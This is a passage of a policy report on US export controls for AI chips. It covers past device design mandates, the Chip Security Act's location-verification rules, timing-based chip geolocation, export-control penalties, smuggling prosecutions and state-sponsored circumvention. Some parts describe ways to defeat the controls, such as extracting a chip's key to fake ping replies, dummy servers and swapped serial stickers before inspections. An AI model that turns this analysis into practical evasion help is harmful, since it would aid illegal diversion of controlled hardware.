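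The file-sharing studies are about people who stood to save the price of an album and who, as Watson and colleagues note, often did not know what was illegal. A firm deciding whether to unlock or smuggle expensive hardware has much more to gain and can ask a lawyer what is legal. The court opinions Asay studied don't provide the missing evidence about firms, because so many of the businesses in them were really individuals.

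The Swedish pattern probably applies to firms. A company's lawyers follow enforcement closely and would notice a lack of prosecutions at least as quickly as Swedish music fans did. Heavy penalties alone did not deter Volkswagen either. But a firm's records make it easier to catch than a household, so the authorities may be better able to keep the threat of prosecution credible.

The British results on website blocking are less encouraging for chip restrictions. Blocking 19 sites worked because some viewers would not spend an evening looking for another one. A company that wants $30 million worth of restricted chips can pay someone to look for a supplier for months, so closing a few dealers would discourage it less.

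The finding that legal services reduce piracy may be the hardest to apply to export controls. Spotify could reduce music piracy because record companies wanted to sell their music to the people who were copying it. Export controls are meant to keep certain goods from certain buyers, so the government cannot offer those buyers a legal way to get them. It can allow sales of a weaker chip, which might satisfy a firm with modest needs, but a firm that needs the best hardware would still have a reason to break the law.

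## What happens when the law requires a control to be built into the device?

A film studio encrypts its discs because copying costs it money. A chip maker has much less reason to build in a control that shows when a chip has gone to a forbidden country, because the customer has already paid for the chip. An anti-circumvention law doesn't help if the maker never installs the control, so legislators who want the control need a design mandate, which is a law against selling the device without it.

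A manufacturer that is legally required to build in a control may only want to satisfy the regulator as cheaply as possible, as Volkswagen did with its emissions controls. Voluntary locks don't have this weakness, because a studio that encrypts its content wants the encryption to work.

### The exception for video recorders

Section 1201 has one design mandate, subsection (k), which covers analogue video recorders. Film companies added pulses to the signal on their tapes that disrupted the circuit that adjusts the strength of the picture in a recorder. Copies were too dim or unstable to watch, but some recorders had circuits that the pulses did not affect. From April 2000, Congress required almost all new analogue recorders to respond to the pulses. In return, it barred film companies and broadcasters from using them to block recording of ordinary free television.

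This mandate was easy to carry out because the technology already existed, most recorders already responded to it, and it had to last only as long as video cassettes were in use.

### Earlier mandates

In 1992, Congress required digital audio recorders to include a copy limit. An owner could copy a CD onto digital tape, but the recorder marked the copy so that other recorders would not duplicate it. The law also banned devices for getting around the limit, six years before section 1201. But it did not cover general-purpose computers, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that it did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, either. By then people were copying music on computers, and few of them owned the kind of recorder the law covered.

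The V-chip, which Congress required in 1996, lets parents block television programmes by their rating. By 2000, manufacturers were putting it in all new sets with screens of 13 inches or more. Owners could leave it switched off, so nobody had much reason to defeat it. The Kaiser Family Foundation found in 2004 that only 15% of parents had used it.

Two mandates meant to protect copyright owners never took effect. A 2002 bill from Senator Ernest Hollings would have banned the sale of almost any digital device without government-approved copy controls. Computer companies fought it, and it never came to a vote. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered makers of digital television receivers to obey the "broadcast flag", a marker in the signal that limited redistribution of a programme. A federal appeals court struck down the order in 2005, two months before the deadline, because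 Congress had not given the FCC power over what a receiver does after the programme has arrived.

Governments have also wanted controls for their own use. The Clipper chip of 1993 encrypted telephone calls, but two government agencies would each hold half of its key so that police with legal authority could listen. The Clinton administration never made the chip compulsory and hoped that government purchases would make it a standard. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that Clipper used a check value of only 16 bits to confirm that a call carried the data police needed. That allowed just 65,536 possible values, so a user could forge the data by trial and error and keep the encryption while shutting the police out. Few private customers wanted the chip anyway, and the plan collapsed within a few years.

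A 1994 law on telephone networks has lasted much longer. It requires American carriers to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to police who have legal authority. The carriers were few, easy to find and dependent on the government for licences, and they complied. But intruders can misuse such a capability. In Greece in 2004, they secretly turned on the interception software in Vodafone's exchanges and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

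| Mandate | Who had to comply | What they had to build | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital audio recorders, 1992 | Makers and importers | A limit on copies of copies | Computers made it irrelevant |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Nobody in the private sector | Encryption that police could open | Few people bought it |
| Telephone networks, 1994 | Carriers and their suppliers | Access for lawful wiretaps | Still in force |
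| V-chip, 1996 | Television makers | Blocking by programme rating | Manufacturers complied, but few parents used it |
| Analogue video recorders, 1998 | Makers and importers | A response to copy-control pulses | The format died out |
| Universal copy controls, 2002 | Makers of almost any digital device | Government-approved copy controls | The bill never came to a vote |
| Broadcast flag, 2003 | Makers of digital television receivers | Limits on redistributing flagged programmes | A court struck it down |

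In 2025 and 2026, legislators in several American states, including New York, Washington and California, proposed requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. This is a harder technical task than most of the earlier ones. A V-chip only has to read a rating that the broadcaster supplies, but a printer would have to recognise a gun part from its shape. The owner could evade the block by altering the design slightly, printing it in pieces or replacing the printer's software with a free alternative. Hobbyists can also build printers from general-purpose parts.

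AI chips are a better candidate for a mandate, at least on the manufacturing side. A handful of companies, most of them American, design the leading chips, and hobbyists can't make substitutes at home.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not gone to forbidden destinations. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on May 8, 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

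The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 3A001.z, and computers in two more, 4A090 and 4A003.z. In practice these are mainly high-performance AI chips and the servers that contain them. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on each product before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The requirement would therefore not apply to a chip already in a foreign data centre until someone lawfully re-exported or transferred it.

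Later versions gave companies more choice. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, lists several permitted mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic attestations by an American company, its subsidiary or another entity the department considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
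- ping-based location verification, which estimates a chip's distance from trusted servers by timing its replies.

The department could require different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies. The amendment exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres, and all chips inside the United States. It also lets the department waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American competitiveness and too many foreign chips escape them. The 2002 copy-control bill had no such provision for foreign competition.

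Congress also gave the department more time in each later version, as Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who has no legal training, compared the original bill with the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The June amendment kept the longer deadlines and weakened one more requirement.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
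|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reporting of diversion and tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory, with a rule due within one year | Optional, with a rule due within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the department finds them appropriate | Department must require them | Department may require them | Department may require them |

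If the Act became law at the end of 2026 with the later deadlines, the first mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2027, and stronger ones until about the end of 2030.

The duty to report also changed in substance. Under the Senate bill, a licence holder would have to tell the department about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The later versions focus on failed checks, which a company would report if its mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. That would catch a chip that stopped replying, which may be the only sign of smuggling the seller sees. But under the June amendment the rule "may include" this duty, so the department could leave it out.

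The Senate bill had no penalty clause of its own. The June amendment treats any violation as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. For the 1,000 unlocked chips in the earlier example, the maximum civil penalty would be $60 million, compared with $2.5 million under section 1201.

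These penalties apply mainly to companies that fail to install, run or report on a mechanism. Neither the Senate bill nor the June amendment directly makes it an offence for a chip's owner to tamper with the mechanism. The department could probably ban tampering through its regulations or licence conditions. Without such a ban, an owner who disabled the location check but left the chip in its approved data centre might not break any rule.

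### Into the defence bill

The House committee approved its text by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The bill's supporters then chose to move it through the full Congress as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga had drafted a similar amendment, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, for the previous year's defence bill.

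By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the new defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The chip measures were still in doubt on November 10, when Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three of them only for possible inclusion in the bill. Two of the three would restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

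Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text but expected to within days. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies will still have a choice of methods.

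R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that putting the Act in the defence bill inhibits debate about it. The objection is fair for the final stage, because members will not vote on the Act separately. However, the committee did vote on it separately, and nobody there opposed it.

### Can chip makers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

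Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act and a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on November 12, that the company's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes him as saying that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, so the account depends on Foster's memory, and he wants the bill to pass.

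Other evidence supports him on the basic technical point. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank that studies AI policy, concluded that companies could soon add timing-based checks fairly cheaply, through software alone. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology backed the bill in June, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though it might well bring them business.

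On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits, Faisal reports. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible. The software may not be able to catch a determined smuggler, and Nvidia has declined to elaborate on that, according to Newsroom America.

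### How to locate a chip by timing

In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer.

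A smuggler can delay the chip's reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer on time while the chip worked in Beijing. The location check therefore depends on hiding a key from the hardware's owner, which is the problem film studios had with DVDs. The June amendment makes this problem harder to solve because it does not direct the department to require any location check that needs physical changes to the chip.

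Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with the alternatives in the report *Tracking AI Chips*. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and mapping a chip's network connections as well as timing.

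In CSET's test, only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence looks much like the inventory software that failed. The attestations the Act permits might not be better, since they rely on a company's account of its own stock.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that qualified, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. But the scenarios rest on assumptions about smuggling and costs, and nobody has tried either method on the scale the Act envisages. Feldgoise said that ping-based checks have serious limitations, that inspectors would still be useful for following up suspicious results, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would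 deter.

Inspections would work better without warning. Rehman notes that the Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which could give a data centre time to move chips in or out, much as lorry drivers remove their magnets before a tachograph inspection. But surprise visits need staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as extremely short of resources. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act's extra work would need just ten full-time employees, costing $12 million through 2031.

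Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, but the Act does not require it, and occasionally checking that a chip is in roughly the right country is much easier. The first objection is stronger, because a chip in an allowed country would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

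### The surveillance objection

Foreign customers may not want hardware that reports to the American government. China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown features, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). No American law required either feature at the time. Nvidia said publicly that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

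CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. That is an overstatement, at least for the June amendment, which says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. This limits what the Act requires but leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged. Some supporters want more. Foster originally planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, and he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter licensing bill in the new year.

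The CAIS Action Fund makes a stronger argument when it says that ping-based checks protect privacy. A timing check reveals a chip's approximate distance from a server and nothing about the work it is doing, so an intruder who took over the system would learn far less than the people who tapped the Greek prime minister's phone. But the Act would also let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. A foreign government could reasonably object to that record, even if each ping revealed little, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to steal it.

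## Do export-control penalties deter the firms and smugglers who move restricted hardware?

The Chip Security Act's penalties would come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which prosecutors already use against chip smugglers. Companies that depend on American suppliers have good reason to fear ECRA. It probably deters small brokers much less, since they can make millions from a single shipment, and it barely affects buyers in China.

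### What the law punishes

To convict someone under ECRA, prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* lets the Commerce Department impose a civil fine for any violation, with no mention of intent, so an exporter who honestly misreads a rule can still owe up to twice the value of the transaction. For small transactions, the maximum was $374,474 per violation in January 2025, according to *Penalties*, a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls.

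A convicted smuggler also forfeits the gross proceeds of the crime. A broker who buys chips for $30 million and sells them for $45 million would owe the whole $45 million, three times the profit.

For a large company, losing access to American goods can be worse than any fine. A denial order bars a company from any transaction covered by the export regulations, and bars everyone else from taking part in an export transaction with it. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. After certain convictions, it can withdraw export privileges for up to ten years.

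The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods, and BIS usually denies it. BIS can add a company to the list without a trial.

### Is disabling a control an offence?

Disabling a control on a lawfully exported chip does not appear to be an offence in itself under current rules. ECRA's list of unlawful acts includes altering a licence or an export document, but not altering hardware. Prosecutors would have to connect the tampering to an act that is on the list.

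A data centre that turned off a chip's location reports to hide a planned shipment to China would be committing an offence, because it intended to evade the regulations. If it only wanted privacy and kept the chip where it was, it probably would not be breaking the law. It is also an offence to use or service a chip knowing that it was exported illegally, so a technician who unlocked smuggled chips could be liable.

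Breaching the terms of a licence is also a violation, so a licence condition against tampering would close this gap. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not leading chip, to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe licence conditions that restrict resale and bar unauthorised remote use of the chips. But they doubt that the United States can enforce even these existing conditions inside China, where a buyer can redirect chips after import or conceal its identity with a shell company.

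Under ECRA, unlike section 1201, prosecutors usually need evidence of where the chip went, who used it or what its owner intended.

### How a denial order stopped ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiring to send American goods to Iran illegally, obstructing justice and lying to investigators. It agreed to penalties of about $1.19 billion, including $300 million that it would owe only if it broke the agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it.

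ZTE had told the American authorities that it was disciplining the employees involved, but it had paid bonuses to dozens of them. In April 2018 BIS activated the denial order, which cut ZTE off from suppliers such as the chip designer Qualcomm. By May 9, ZTE had stopped its main operations.

President Trump then intervened after China's leader, Xi Jinping, appealed to him. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept BIS-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the order in July. The earlier fine had not stopped ZTE from misleading the regulator, but three months without American parts forced it to replace its leadership.

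The case predates ECRA, but denial orders still work in much the same way. They are most powerful against a company that can't replace its American suppliers. Huawei, a larger Chinese company, lost much of its phone business after the United States added it to the Entity List in 2019, then returned in 2023 with a phone built around an advanced Chinese-made processor. Each restriction also gives other Chinese companies a reason to find suppliers beyond American control.

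### What Seagate and Cadence paid

Seagate, an American hard-drive maker, sold 7.4 million drives to Huawei in 2020 and 2021 without a licence. Its two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei. Seagate said it had believed the sales were legal, but agreed in 2023 to pay a civil penalty of $300 million over five years. BIS also imposed a denial order but suspended it.

Cadence, which makes chip-design software, sold tools to a Chinese military university on the Entity List, and some employees knew the customer was using another name. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty.

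| Company | Sales concerned | Penalty | Penalty compared with sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2017 | About $32 million of American goods sent to Iran | $892 million, plus $300 million in reserve | 28 times, without the reserve |
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45 million | About $140 million | 3 times |

The ratio for ZTE is somewhat misleading because the American goods were only part of Iranian contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Seagate's penalty was about 14% of the current maximum, which is twice the transaction value, or $2.2 billion.

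BIS said Seagate's penalty was more than twice its estimated profit from the sales. If the penalty had been exactly twice the profit, a company in Seagate's position would have lost money on average only if its chance of being caught was above 50%. For Cadence, that threshold is at most about 32%, which assumes every dollar of sales was profit. These fines would deter a company that weighed only the fine against the profit if BIS caught a large share of violators, but not otherwise. This calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the risk of a denial order, which probably matter more to most managers.

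### The chip cases of 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors have brought several large cases over Nvidia chips, mostly under ECRA and laws against smuggling and conspiracy. By December 1, 2026, there were five cases with 14 defendants, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Outcomes so far include guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

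A Tampa case from November 2025 involves the smallest sums. The indictment accuses four people of using a company called Janford Realtor to send 400 A100 chips, an older model, to China. Fortune (2025) reported that law enforcement stopped two later shipments.

In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, according to Newsio (2025). *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, counts 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicates reached China.

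The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, a Taiwanese manager named Steven Chang and a contractor named Willy Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. That sum covers servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that most of these servers went to China, but Epoch AI notes that it specifically traces only $510 million worth there.

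Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang remains at large in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and third countries to smuggle servers to China. No court has ruled on these claims. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that prosecutors traced $176 million in wire payments.

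The Super Micro case also suggests how far smugglers will go to defeat an inspection. Prosecutors describe two deceptions, neither of which required breaking a chip's security. They allege that inspectors from the company's compliance team counted 2,107 non-working dummy servers because the real ones had already gone to China. They also say that a recording shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection.

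Punishment has been slow. The alleged scheme began in about October 2023, and the court will not sentence Sun until September 2027.

### How many chips get through?

A figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 matches two estimates that measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 physical chips were smuggled, with a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. It also reports an estimate of 452,000 "H100-equivalents" from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology policy. This unit measures computing power, so a chip faster than Nvidia's H100 counts as more than one. Epoch AI's own central estimate in that unit is about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

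ChinaTalk projected its figure from an earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS had extrapolated from known cases and concluded that smugglers probably moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but that the total could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI estimated total chip diversion in two ways and combined the results. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up the rest, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diversion. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each.

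The quarter is a guess informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, those of Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also make up about 89% of the 282,000. Epoch AI's figure for Megaspeed comes from press reports that its data centres held far fewer chips than it had imported. If the allegation against either company is wrong, the first method's estimate would be much lower.

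### The odds for a smuggler

These figures allow a rough estimate of *p*, the chance of punishment. American prosecutors had brought charges over about 145,000 of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, or 22% of its central estimate. That share falls to 11% if only half of the Super Micro servers reached China, and to under 1% if Super Micro is excluded.

These figures are shares of chips, so the chance that a particular smuggler faces charges could be quite different. For a broker working from the United States, 10% seems a reasonable guess, though 2% or 30% would also fit the evidence.

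Suppose a broker buys 1,000 chips at $30,000 each and sells them in China for $45,000 each. This markup is modest, since Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The broker's benefit, *B*, is $15 million. Shell companies, false papers and extra freight cost $3 million (*c*), and the broker would pay $40 million to avoid prison and forfeiture (*F*). If the chance of punishment, *p*, is 10%, then *c* + *pF* is $7 million, which is less than *B*, so the broker goes ahead.

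To deter this broker, the authorities would have to raise either the chance of punishment above 30% or the cost of punishment above $120 million. But few brokers own that much, and ECRA already allows 20 years in prison.

A broker is more likely to be caught the more shipments they make. If each shipment had a 5% chance of exposing the broker, ten shipments would together have a 40% chance. Epoch AI also points out that catching a smuggler once can reveal earlier shipments. The law may therefore limit how long a smuggling business survives without stopping anyone from starting one.

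Hsu, for example, seems to have treated the loss of a shipment as a business expense. BIS agents detained the shipment in Atlanta in early 2025. He responded by switching to warehouses near New York, where workers allegedly put a fake company's name on the chips, The Wire China reported.

Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled computing power roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the maximum penalties barely changed. But Washington tightened its controls in 2025, which made smuggling more profitable, so smugglers may have moved even more without the threat of prison.

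### Too few investigators

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 for both licensing and enforcement. The Super Micro scheme alone allegedly involved 13 times that amount. Congress has since raised the budget to roughly $235 million, but staffing is also a problem. In 2025 the bureau had just one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, although smugglers often send chips through Malaysia and Singapore. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes staff departures and licensing delays.

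Interference may also have kept investigators from doing their jobs. Dozens of the department's investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators were so frustrated by interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. The account relies on insiders, including a former official who said that "cases died inside Commerce". If it is accurate, the chance of punishment fell for reasons unrelated to the law or the budget.

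Some changes have made smuggling riskier. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) recounts that American authorities have hidden trackers in the packaging of selected server shipments, and sometimes inside the servers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Prosecutors in the Los Angeles case say that exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not require licences at the time, so shipments declared as going there attracted less scrutiny.

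### Suppliers, brokers and buyers

A large supplier has the most to lose, but it rarely needs to smuggle anything. It can sell to a plausible customer in Southeast Asia and avoid asking where the chips will go next. This preserves a sale it would lose by asking, but BIS may later prove that it should have known. In a March 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee reminded the Commerce Department that, under BIS guidance, "self-blinding" does not protect an exporter and can increase its punishment.

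Suppliers respond to scrutiny. Nvidia announced a new compliance officer on November 30, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress. The officer would report to Huang and the board. But a denial order against Nvidia would also damage the American AI industry, so its managers have less reason than ZTE's to expect one from BIS. Fines and charges against individual managers are more believable threats.

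A small broker has no such reputation to protect and can abandon a shell company after a few shipments. The threat of prison matters more to a broker than a fine, but only if the broker lives somewhere American authorities can arrest them or request extradition. Shutting down one broker may also do little to reduce supply. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers of restricted chips in China, where selling them is legal, according to Epoch AI.

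Buyers in China face the least risk. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. BIS can put a buyer on the Entity List, but a company already on the list has little more to lose. Current American rules also generally allow buyers to rent chips in foreign data centres.

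Legal sales of less advanced chips may draw some buyers away from smugglers. A House committee found that the United States approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for sale to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That is almost twice Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled in two years. But Epoch AI notes that the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the Financial Times found were the most sought after on China's black market in 2025.

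Legal sales can also make smugglers harder to punish, because a defendant can reasonably ask why selling a chip threatened national security if the president later approved sales of the same model. In June 2026 a federal judge in Houston ordered prosecutors in a chip-smuggling case to give the defence private White House communications about the relaxed policy. The judge had indicated that refusing to hand them over would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

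The buyer may also be a government. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. If so, American courts can imprison the seller but not the customer, which can look for another broker.

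## What can be done when a state sponsors the theft or circumvention?

Governments have seldom changed a foreign state's behaviour by prosecuting its agents. Cutting off supplies to its companies has had more effect, but a state with supplies of its own can retaliate by withholding them. Most of the evidence comes from American efforts to stop China from acquiring trade secrets, because no government appears to have publicly punished another for breaking a restriction built into a chip.

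### Why ordinary law falls short

In 2012 American prosecutors charged Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, with stealing DuPont's method for making a white pigment. The California engineer who had supplied the method received a 15-year prison sentence, but Pangang did not stand trial until July 2026. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, judges repeatedly ruled that prosecutors had not properly delivered the summons, and those rulings helped prompt a rule change in 2016.

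Pangang also claimed sovereign immunity. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because the Chinese government did not directly own a majority of the company, and in 2025 it held that state control alone did not confer immunity under older judge-made law either. A ministry or an army unit would have had a much stronger claim. Prosecutors dropped the charges a week into the trial without explaining why, and cannot refile them.

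Evidence is another problem. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, pointed out that proving a hacking charge against Chinese officers in open court would reveal much about how the United States spies on China. Prosecutors may also prove a theft but not the government's part in it. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets and of economic espionage. In August 2026 the judge acquitted him on the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that he meant to benefit the Chinese government (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). The Justice Department is appealing.

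A government can also make circumvention a legal duty. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, so an engineer could hardly cite an American licence condition to refuse an order to unlock a chip. A 2021 law forbids anyone in China to hand data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. Another 2021 law forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory, lets the injured party sue those that do, and allows China to impose its own sanctions. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) describes China's use of this law as cautious. China added 113 entities to its sanctions list in 2024 but only 39 in 2025, mostly defence companies with no civilian business in China.

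### The officers charged in 2014

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes these as the first hacking charges against known state actors. None of the five appears to have faced an American court.

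Charges against state-sponsored hackers usually don't lead to arrests. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) counted 24 American cases against 93 people whom prosecutors had linked, or seemed to have linked, to hacking or online influence operations by China, Russia, Iran, Syria or North Korea. Police had arrested 6% of them, or five or six people.

The most important arrests happened abroad. Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers find files on American aircraft, a month after the 2014 indictment of Chinese military officers. Chinese officials reportedly took his arrest more seriously than the indictment. In 2018 Belgium extradited Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years. He went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024, so even a successful prosecution was more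 useful to the United States for bargaining than for lasting punishment.

In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018), Goldsmith and Williams called the policy a "magnificent failure". They argued that restricting a few officers' travel could not outweigh commercial gains worth billions, and that publicising a theft without punishing it makes the victim look defenceless. Hinck and Maurer see more value in the charges, because they come with detailed evidence that allies can examine. Twelve allies issued statements condemning China's behaviour when the United States charged two more hackers in December 2018. But Hinck and Maurer also conclude that the threat of charges did not make China comply.

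### The 2015 pledge

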